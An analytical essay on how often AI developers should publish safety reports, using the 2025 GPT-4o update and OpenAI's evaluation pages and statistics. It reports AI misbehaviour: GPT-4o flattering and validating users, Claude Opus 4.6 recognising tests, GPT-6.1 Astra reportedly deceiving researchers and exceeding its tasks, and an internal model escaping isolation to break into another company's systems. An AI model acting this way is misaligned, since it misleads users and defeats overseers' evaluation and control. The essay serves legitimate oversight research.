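Public companies in the United States follow shared accounting standards, which determine, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. AI developers have no equivalent, so they choose their own tests and settings and can change them when they like. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that model cards "may be updated from time-to-time", for example with new evaluations when a model improves, but sets no date or rule for doing so. In Britain, more than a third of companies met a loose quarterly reporting requirement with text alone. A rule that made AI companies report more often without specifying what they must measure could easily have the same result.

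Developers use outside testers. Google's Argon report includes independent testing for several kinds of risk, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, which are separate from its system cards. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so a tester chosen by the developer is not necessarily less independent than an auditor. The bigger difference is that auditors check accounts against a common standard. An outside tester can find that a model is easy to misuse, but there is no agreed threshold at which a safety report fails.

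Model tests have one advantage over accounts. A developer that has kept an old model can run a new test on it, whereas nobody can go back and observe last year's sales. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which launched before researchers had a benchmark for how well a model can control its written reasoning. When they later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored higher than all the current models. A launch report could not have included that result, so there is a case for reporting again on models that have hardly changed.

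### The cost of a late report

When a company reports late, some investors buy or sell at the wrong price. Often one investor loses and another gains, and Arif and De George found that the price can correct when the report appears. But a late safety report can leave people exposed to harm that no later correction will undo. Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

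A rough calculation shows how much a delay could matter. If a flaw has a probability p of causing harm on any day, and the harm would cost H, then leaving it in place for d days has an expected cost of about

d × p × H

when the total probability is small. Suppose p is one in 10,000 and H is $10 billion. Each day then costs $1 million on average, and moving from quarterly to monthly reports, which cuts the average delay by about 30 days, would be worth $30 million for that flaw.

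That saving appears only if the report leads someone to fix the flaw sooner. A developer often knows about a problem before it publishes anything, as OpenAI did when its monitoring detected the faulty o4-mini update. A faster schedule helps most when preparing the report uncovers a problem, or when outsiders force a company to fix one it would have left alone. Faster reporting can do harm if the report describes a weakness that attackers can still use. The developer should then fix the weakness before publishing the details, and tell a regulator in the meantime if the repair will take long.

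## Reports tied to launches: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A rule that requires a report at each launch covers new models quickly but sets no deadline for reporting later changes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse whatever they felt.

### Five major updates in a year

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. By the following May, it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new training. OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches" and published release notes for updates. It later admitted that these notes had said too little. It did not proactively announce the April update because it expected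 the change to be subtle.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April and made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect mental health and encourage risky behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

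### How harmless changes added up

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The model's behaviour therefore depends on the weight given to each signal.

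The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

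An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user. The main signal scores the honest answer 3 points higher. Two proposed changes would each move the total 2 points towards flattery.

| Changes included | Lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3 |
| Either one alone | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Both | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 |

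With either change alone, training still favours honesty, so a developer that tests the changes one at a time will approve both. Together, they cause the model to flatter users. The remedy is to test the model with both changes. OpenAI also did that, but it had no test for flattery at that stage.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, while the results of bad advice may take months to appear. The manager in Gigler and colleagues' model has a similar problem, because investors see the early profit long before they see whether the project was good.

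### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions, some on subjects such as maths and coding and others used to assess its personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

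The results of OpenAI's A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared. The tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the updated model to earn better ratings.

A small trial can miss rare harms even when it measures the right thing. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A week's trial with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, but a release to 500 million people would harm about 5,000 of them each week.

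The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested how the model answered questions about suicide and health. Its tests for deception and for hallucination, where a model makes things up, mainly tracked progress over time. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

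The experienced staff who talk to each new version, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite their unease because the numbers from real users were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

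A company would release few updates if it stopped every one that made a few testers uneasy. But a change to a model's personality is rarely urgent, so delaying this update by a week to investigate further would have done little harm.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thinks the company should obviously have had tests for sycophancy, and in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he also asks what those tests would have shown. A test can stop an update only if someone has decided what result is unacceptable. It is harder to agree on how much flattery is too much than on whether a model should explain how to make a weapon.

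### Why a calendar report would have come too late

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly once the update was in use.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and, late that night, changed the system prompt to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
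| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

A monthly report with a coverage date of 30 April would have described the restored model. If the report also had to list every change made during the month and came out 30 days later, users would have learned of the problem on 30 May, 36 days after the release began. A quarterly report under the same rules would have come out on 30 July, 97 days after the release began. OpenAI published its account after eight days.

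Even weekly reports might not have helped, because they would have contained the same reassuring results OpenAI had already seen. Only a check before the release could have protected users, and it would have had to include a test for sycophancy.

A reporting rule could have made the missing test easier to notice. Suppose OpenAI had to publish a short table with every update, containing one row for each kind of behaviour its own rules discourage. The row for sycophancy would have been blank, and someone inside or outside the company might have asked why. The table would not help with faults nobody had thought of, but OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a fault.

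### Greenblatt's case against launch deadlines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks there are large downsides to the natural response of requiring more work before every release. He is mainly discussing when companies should have to disclose information, though he says the question also applies to other safety duties.

His first objection is that companies are often in a great hurry to release models, and a launch is already complicated. If a safety document can hold up the launch, everyone involved will be under pressure to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers will drop other work to help, and may get less done than they would with a later deadline.

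He also thinks that most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment. By launch day, the model may already have been stolen or caused harm inside the company. A rule based on public releases could encourage people to believe that a model is safe until it is released. It would also leave out models that companies never release, which matters most if those models are far more capable than anything the public can use.

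Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports, or else a deadline of about a month after each launch. He would also require reports on some internal models. A company might have to include an internal model in its next quarterly report if the model was clearly more capable than its public ones and staff had used it for longer than a set period. To reduce the burden, a regulator could apply this rule only to models above a certain capability level and let the company wait a few months before publishing.

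He does not recommend requiring reports before internal use begins, at least while progress is no faster than when he wrote. Such a requirement would worsen the rush, companies would resist describing unannounced models, and it can be hard to say when internal use starts.

The table uses two invented models, M and N, to illustrate what these schedules would reveal. In the last column, the quarterly reports are the same as before but also cover internal models.

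| Event | System card on launch day | Report within a month of launch | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| M retrained, 12 March | Not covered | Not covered | 30 April |
| N in internal use, from 1 May | 25 July | By 25 August | 30 July |
| M given new tools, 15 May | Not covered | Not covered | 30 July |
| Faulty update to M, 3–7 June | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Giving companies an extra month after a launch may improve the report, but it doesn't make them report on updates. Quarterly reports, as in Greenblatt's version, would cover more updates but would still miss a short-lived fault like the one in GPT-4o.

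### Using an old model as evidence about a new one

A report published after a model is in use cannot prevent the risks the model has already posed. Greenblatt accepts this and thinks such a report is useful mainly as evidence about later models. For example, if a company's safeguards were more than good enough for its January model, they are probably good enough for a slightly stronger model in March.

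The reasoning works only if models improve gradually and the safeguards are somewhat stronger than current models require. Greenblatt suggests that a company's safeguards should be sufficient for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six.

With quarterly reports and a 30-day lag, the latest published results can be up to 121 days old. A six-month buffer, about 183 days, covers that with around 60 days to spare. If progress doubled in speed, those 121 days would bring as much improvement as 242 days do now, and the same buffer would be about 60 days too short. Monthly reports would fix this, since results would be at most about 60 days old, equivalent to 120 days at the present pace. Greenblatt also says that reports would have to come more often if AI began to speed up its own development.

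This kind of buffer protects against growth in a model's abilities, but the GPT-4o update changed how the model tended to behave. Results from the previous version would have given false reassurance about the updated one. Earlier results are therefore more useful for judging whether a model could help with a weapon than for judging how it will treat a distressed user after its next update.

### How long outside testers get

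Greenblatt's claim about haste fits what developers have disclosed about outside testing. The table is from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
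| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of these periods are much shorter than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. Outside testers, however, seem to have had some version of the original GPT-4o for about ten weeks before it launched in May 2024. The list includes only models for which someone disclosed a testing period, so it may not be typical. Differences between testers also make it hard to say whether they are getting less time.

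The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, looked at the longest continuous access each company gave an outside tester before release. In 2025 this was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI, although xAI supplied its own figure in a survey response and did not name its testers. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after many of its staff had started using the model, which supports Greenblatt's point about internal deployment.

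Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take "a significant amount of time", as miclchen quotes from the system card. Apollo received a first version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February.

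Lack of time was only part of the problem. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Apollo could not get meaningful results because the model was too good at recognising tests, and Anthropic treated this serious warning as a minor detail. The two explanations are compatible, because a tester whose usual experiments no longer work needs time to design new ones. Apollo's preliminary testing had found no egregious misalignment, as gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) reports, and Anthropic (2026) included its own long alignment assessment in the card. Still, readers did not get the independent judgement they might have had with another month.

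Some of Anthropic's tests had also stopped producing clear results. On one measure of research ability, the model sped up a piece of work by a factor of 427, when the threshold was 100. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and general impressions to judge how well the model could work on its own. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* argues that model abilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic can keep its formal tests up to date. A later deadline might help, but only if the company used the time to build better tests.

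None of this shows that mandatory reports cause the haste. Anthropic did not have to wait for Apollo's assessment and launched without it. If the assessment had been mandatory, Anthropic might have delayed the launch or pressed Apollo to work faster and less thoroughly. Greenblatt expects companies to rush, which seems likely when a competitor is about to release a model.

A later deadline does not guarantee a better report. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the report meager. Once a model is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry and may not use the extra time well, so Greenblatt's extra month would need a fixed end date and a required list of contents. Companies can also launch a product without a new system card, as OpenAI did with o3-pro.

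### Duties that act before harm

A good reply to Greenblatt is that only a duty that can stop a release takes effect before the public is at risk. With a pre-release test for sycophancy, OpenAI could have caught GPT-4o's flattery before users were exposed to it, whereas people could have learned of it from a quarterly report in July.

OpenAI has since shown that a check before launch can stop a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. It made this decision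 in a month when it had already launched three other models, so commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns.

But the decision was voluntary. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision and said that such choices should not depend only on a company's own process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. A rule requiring a system card at launch would not have applied here, because the model never launched. Greenblatt's quarterly reports could have covered the model if staff had used it for long enough.

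Safety tests and the report on them can have different deadlines. A developer usually publishes the system card when the model comes out, so outsiders have no chance to object first. The public's protection before launch comes from the tests and the company's willingness to act on the results. A rule could require a core set of tests, with agreed limits, before each release or substantial update, and allow a few more weeks for the full report. Release would still depend on the tests, but researchers would have more time to write the report. A one-page summary published at launch would give users the main results.

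Under this compromise, a test that can block a release still has to finish on time, so some of the pressure that worries Greenblatt would remain. A developer could reduce that pressure by automating the core tests and running them throughout training, but outside experiments of the kind Apollo wanted to develop are harder to automate.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when its only evidence was a tester's impression. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. It had concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch", so it said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Soon afterwards it opened a public page of ongoing test results.

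These promises addressed most of the faults OpenAI had described. In them, OpenAI did not say what level of sycophancy would stop an update, or commit to a system card for each update. A list of known limitations in the April 2025 announcement would not have included flattery, because the company did not know about it.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has since committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need revision. It has also committed to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk. These commitments might still not cover a similar update to GPT-4o. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes its approach to harmful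 manipulation as at an early stage. Sycophancy does not clearly fit any of these categories.

In 2026 OpenAI began moving some checks earlier in a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models, and that these documents should eventually become safety cases, which are full arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. The requirement would address risks that arise long before launch, but it would also add the kind of blocking deadline that Greenblatt thinks people will rush to meet.

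On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, as the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains.

| Stage | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolation from the internet and constant monitoring |
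| Internal deployment | Tests of alignment, and of how easily people can monitor the model, before staff use it in ordinary work |
| External deployment | Further safety evaluations and a system card, with outside testing for the most capable models |

Before general internal use, OpenAI also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. Before a public release, it reviews warnings from that internal use. The new rules came after an internal research model escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI did not plan to release that model, so a system card might never have described it.

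The reviews answer part of Greenblatt's objection because they apply before a model reaches the public. But the system card still comes at the last stage, so outsiders may wait months to learn what an internal review found. The company also says it will investigate every safeguard failure and disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreements. How well this works will depend on what the group considers appropriate.

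OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders work more closely with its systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the new rules, announced a pilot with the research groups METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. An embedded assessor would not have to start from scratch ten days before a launch. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

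One company's rules also do little about the competition that makes launches rushed. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed agreed levels of ability. OpenAI wants the first check to examine how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed an exact threshold or explained what a developer would have to do to pass.

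## A running results page: OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, twelve days after publishing its detailed account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page where it could post safety results without waiting for a launch. Readers could pick a test and compare several models on it. A developer with such a page can add scores whenever it changes a model, so the public could in principle see the effect the same day. But the page is useful only if the developer keeps updating it and if scores from different months are comparable.

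### What the hub covered

The hub opened with four kinds of test, all of them on text.

| Test | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Whether the model avoided answers that break OpenAI's rules, and whether it still helped with harmless requests |
| Jailbreaks | Whether it held out against prompts written to get round its safety training |
| Hallucinations | How often it got facts wrong without access to the web |
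| Instruction hierarchy | Whether it put OpenAI's instructions before an app developer's, and a developer's before a user's |

None of these measured sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI said the results covered a subset of its safety tests and told readers to consult the system cards as well.

OpenAI promised to update the hub "periodically". *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025) reported that the updates would coincide with major changes to models. This is closer to reporting at each launch than to reporting on a fixed schedule, and it could easily have missed a change that seemed as minor as the GPT-4o update.

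Only some of the later changes are easy to trace. The first version showed results for models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.5, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. An undated tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, describes a later version that had a harder set of conversations called Production Benchmarks and a revised test of factual accuracy. OpenAI kept the older set of disallowed requests in that version but described it as largely saturated.

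In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) still listed the hub among its transparency measures. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded that by September 2026 OpenAI's main safety page linked to a "deployment safety hub" instead. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the original. OpenAI never gave a date for the next update, so nobody can tell whether an update is overdue.

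The newer site, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, is mainly a list of system cards and addenda. It covers updates as well as launches. In October 2026, OpenAI added one document for an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another for a further update to GPT-6 Luna on the 29th. OpenAI also dates its corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and according to a change log, the company expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish six days later. The reporting is now more timely, but anyone who wants to follow a model's safety over a year now has to compare separate cards, and the scores in them often don't match.

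### How tests wear out

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its models were all scoring near the maximum on the older tests. It built the new ones around cases those models handled badly.

Removing easy questions from a test can lower a model's score sharply even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. In December 2025 OpenAI said that it had removed the questions that all its models consistently handled safely from a jailbreak test called StrongReject. Suppose a model fails 20 questions on a 1,000-question test, a score of 98%. If the developer drops 900 questions that every model passes, the same model fails 20 out of 100 and scores 80%.

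A saturated test can no longer show progress, but it can still be worth running because it will show if a model gets worse. In August 2026, every model OpenAI scored on one prompt injection test resisted at least 99.8% of the attacks, so a fall to 95% would be alarming.

Harder tests also tend to favour newer models. If a developer collects conversations in which the old model failed, a new model will probably do better on them, even if it has just as many weaknesses elsewhere. OpenAI introduced its test for users showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania when it retrained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025. The old version gave acceptable answers 27.3% of the time and the new one 92.6%. Much of the improvement is probably real, since OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, but the choice of conversations may account for some of it.

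### One measure through six cards

OpenAI also tests how its models respond in difficult conversations about self-harm. It has published the results for its Instant models, the quick-answering versions in ChatGPT, in six successive cards.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 October, compared GPT-5 Instant before and after the retraining. In conversations about an intention to self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 87.4% to 93.3%. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two versions. Both now scored 89.3%, so the improvement had disappeared. On a companion test about instructions for self-harm, both versions scored about five points higher than before.

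OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the December card for GPT-5.2, replaced the two self-harm scores with one. The later scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026).

| Acceptable answers on self-harm | Nov. card | Dec. card | March card | May card | Aug. card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 90.9% and 95.0% | 92.5% | 87.4% | 83.6% | – |
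| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | 93.8% | 92.3% | 93.6% | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 89.5% | 88.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | – | 87.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | – | – | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | – | – | – | 93.4% |

Each column compares models on one version of the test, but changes across a row are much harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 Instant's score fell from 92.5% in December to 83.6% in May, and a reader can't tell whether the conversations became harder, the automatic grader became stricter or the model changed. The model could have changed because OpenAI retests the latest version of each old model, which may not be the version it launched.

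Even comparisons within a column depend on the test. GPT-5.2 Instant led GPT-5.1 Instant by 1.3 points in December, 4.9 in March and 10.0 in May.

The breaks are larger in other categories. On requests about non-violent crime, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 85.3% in November, 65.6% in March and 90.7% in May. On self-harm prompts that include an image, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 98.2% in the May card. OpenAI retested the original GPT-5.5 Instant for the August card, and it scored 86.8%, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.3%. The newer model therefore did better by more than five points on the same test, although comparing its score with the one in the May card would suggest a decline of six points.

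In August OpenAI warned readers that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with new ones, because its rules, graders and data change over time. The warning is welcome, but readers also need to know which of these changed and by how much. Willison, the software developer who had commented on the GPT-4o update, complained in 2025 that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about the Production Benchmarks beyond the category names.

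Shared names add to the confusion. When OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT in August, it left an earlier version with the same name in its programming tool Codex. OpenAI distinguishes them by month in the card.

### Keeping a series readable

The most useful remedy is to retest the old model whenever the test changes. OpenAI already does this because it keeps revising its tests, as it explained in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It could improve these comparisons by keeping an exact copy of each launched model and giving the date of every version it tests. It did give dates for both versions of GPT-5 Instant in the October 2025 addendum, and on the web page for the March card it said it had tested the version of GPT-5.3 Instant shipped on 26 February.

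A developer that replaces a test can also run the old and new ones together for one release. Suppose model M scores 98% on the old test and its successor N scores 88% on the new one. N looks worse. If the developer runs both tests on both models, it might find this:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| M | 98% | 80% |
| N | 99% | 88% |

N scores better on both tests. Readers can't use the overlap to convert scores from one test to the other, because another pair of models could score the same on one and very differently on the other. In May 2026 OpenAI merged its separate tests for hate and harassment. It explained the merger, but it could also have published the two old scores for one more release.

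A developer can make longer comparisons easier by keeping part of its test fixed. It could, for example, leave half of the prompts and their grading rules unchanged for two years and replace the other half as models improve. If it saves the old models' answers, it can grade them again when it has to change the grader, which takes less compute than running the models again. Grader errors can affect results, and OpenAI attributed some of GPT-5.2 Instant's apparent jailbreak failures to them.

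These remedies make one developer's results comparable over time. That also matters for the EU's code of practice, under which some new models get lighter treatment if they resemble one already assessed. The remedies don't help with comparisons between companies, which disclose very different amounts about their tests, as the Future of Life Institute has documented.

### Results with and without safeguards

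OpenAI runs most of these tests without the filters and other protections used in ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 91.4% for sexual content doesn't show how often users see such material, because OpenAI adds a separate safeguard against it. Another developer might test the whole product and get a much better score with an identical model.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, wants companies to publish both what a model could do before any safety measures and what it does once they are in place. To illustrate the difference, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, measured four models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

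| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Chemistry scores alone would not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, nor would compliance rates alone distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini if someone found a way round the safeguards. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions instead. They describe the exercise as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

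Publishing results both with and without safeguards is even more useful when a model keeps changing. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 10% of attacks, and a filter might stop 80% of those answers, so that 2% of attacks succeed. If an update raises the model's own rate to 20% and the developer tightens the filter until it stops 90%, the product's failure rate is still 2%, and only the result without safeguards would show that the developer now depends much more on the filter.

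When OpenAI tests a model "without safeguards", it removes the filters but keeps the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues want companies to measure dangerous abilities before adding any safety measures, using a version that rarely refuses. A complete report would cover the model before safety training, after it, and inside the finished product. Where exact scores for dangerous abilities are too sensitive to publish, the researchers would accept a statement of whether the model passed a threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to be able to test the unprotected models themselves.

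### How many prompts a comparison needs

Scores can vary by chance even when the test stays the same. If a model fails 2% of the time, a developer who tries 500 prompts should expect 10 failures, but 6 or 14 would not be unusual.

Researchers often design a comparison to have 5% significance, meaning that an unchanged model appears to have changed 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning that they have an 80% chance of noticing a real change of a given size. If each version gets its own random set of prompts, the number of prompts per version is about

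n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the old failure rate, q is the new one, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power.

| Rise in failure rate | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | about 590 |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | about 3,800 |

If a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, a developer testing 500 prompts per version can reliably detect only a rise to a little over 5%. A rise to 3% would mean 50% more harmful answers, but the developer would miss it about five times in six.

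Some of OpenAI's tests seem to be much smaller than this. The extremism scores in its August card are 90.6%, 92.5% and 94.3%, which match 48, 49 and 50 passes out of 53 prompts. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but if it is 53, a single answer changes the score by almost two points, and a comparison of separate samples could reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% only if it rose above 20%. In the May card, the score for hateful content fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, and OpenAI did not mark the fall as statistically significant.

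Using the same prompts for both versions can make a comparison far more sensitive. In May OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which excludes the prompts on which both versions pass or both fail, and calculates how often chance alone would split the remaining changes at least as unevenly between better and worse. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 500 prompts and the new one fails 20. If the new version fails the same 10 and another 10, all the changes are for the worse, and chance would produce a split that uneven only 0.2% of the time. If it instead passes the original 10 and fails 20 others, 20 changes are for the worse and 10 are for the better. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

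When both versions are tested on the same prompts, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% takes about 800 prompts if the new version fails every prompt the old one failed, and about 3,800 if the two versions' failures are unrelated. Real models usually fall between these two cases.

Running each prompt several times is no substitute for having more prompts. If a model always fails one particular prompt out of 50, running all 50 ten times gives 10 failures in 500 answers, but those failures count as only one piece of evidence because they all come from the same prompt. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in December 2025, warning that its margins of error for some ability tests could be too narrow because they reflected variation between attempts but not all the variation between problems.

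### False alarms and slow declines

The more often a developer compares versions, the more often chance will produce an apparent change. With k independent comparisons of an unchanged model, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the comparisons. With twelve comparisons a year, each one has to meet a 0.42% threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to about 5%, but the developer needs more prompts to detect a real change.

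| Comparisons a year | Chance of a false alarm, uncorrected | Prompts per version to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | about 4,600 |
| 4 | 19% | about 5,400 |
| 12 | 46% | about 6,700 |

These figures are for a single measure. The main table of the August card alone has eight categories of disallowed content. Eight independent comparisons have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a developer that made them every month should expect about five a year.

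An approach that takes less testing is to repeat the test with new prompts only after an alarm. If both tests use the 5% standard, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.25% for each comparison, or about 3% over twelve. The second test should be larger than the first, because two tests that each detect 80% of real changes together confirm only 64%.

Frequent comparisons can also miss a slow decline in safety. If the failure rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, no single month will look unusual, but a rate that began at 2% will reach 4.4% after a year. The developer should compare each version with the original launch version as well as with last month's.

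When a score falls significantly, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable messages was 96.7% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant and 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it in August. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. It promised to investigate the discrepancy between the two results. Such trials are small, and OpenAI had acknowledged in November 2025 that their results have wide margins of error. OpenAI deserves credit for including the unfavourable score in the card.

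### Training towards a fixed test

Keeping the same prompts for years makes scores comparable, but it also gives a developer more time to train towards them, deliberately or not.

OpenAI's prompt injection results show how large the effect could be. GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 57.5% of attacks hidden in simulated emails, and GPT-5.2 Instant resisted 99.7%. OpenAI disclosed in the December card that the test came from the same body of data it had used for training, so the result did not show how well the model would resist new kinds of attack. The same card's test of cybersecurity requests used examples that did not overlap with the training data, so its results are easier to trust.

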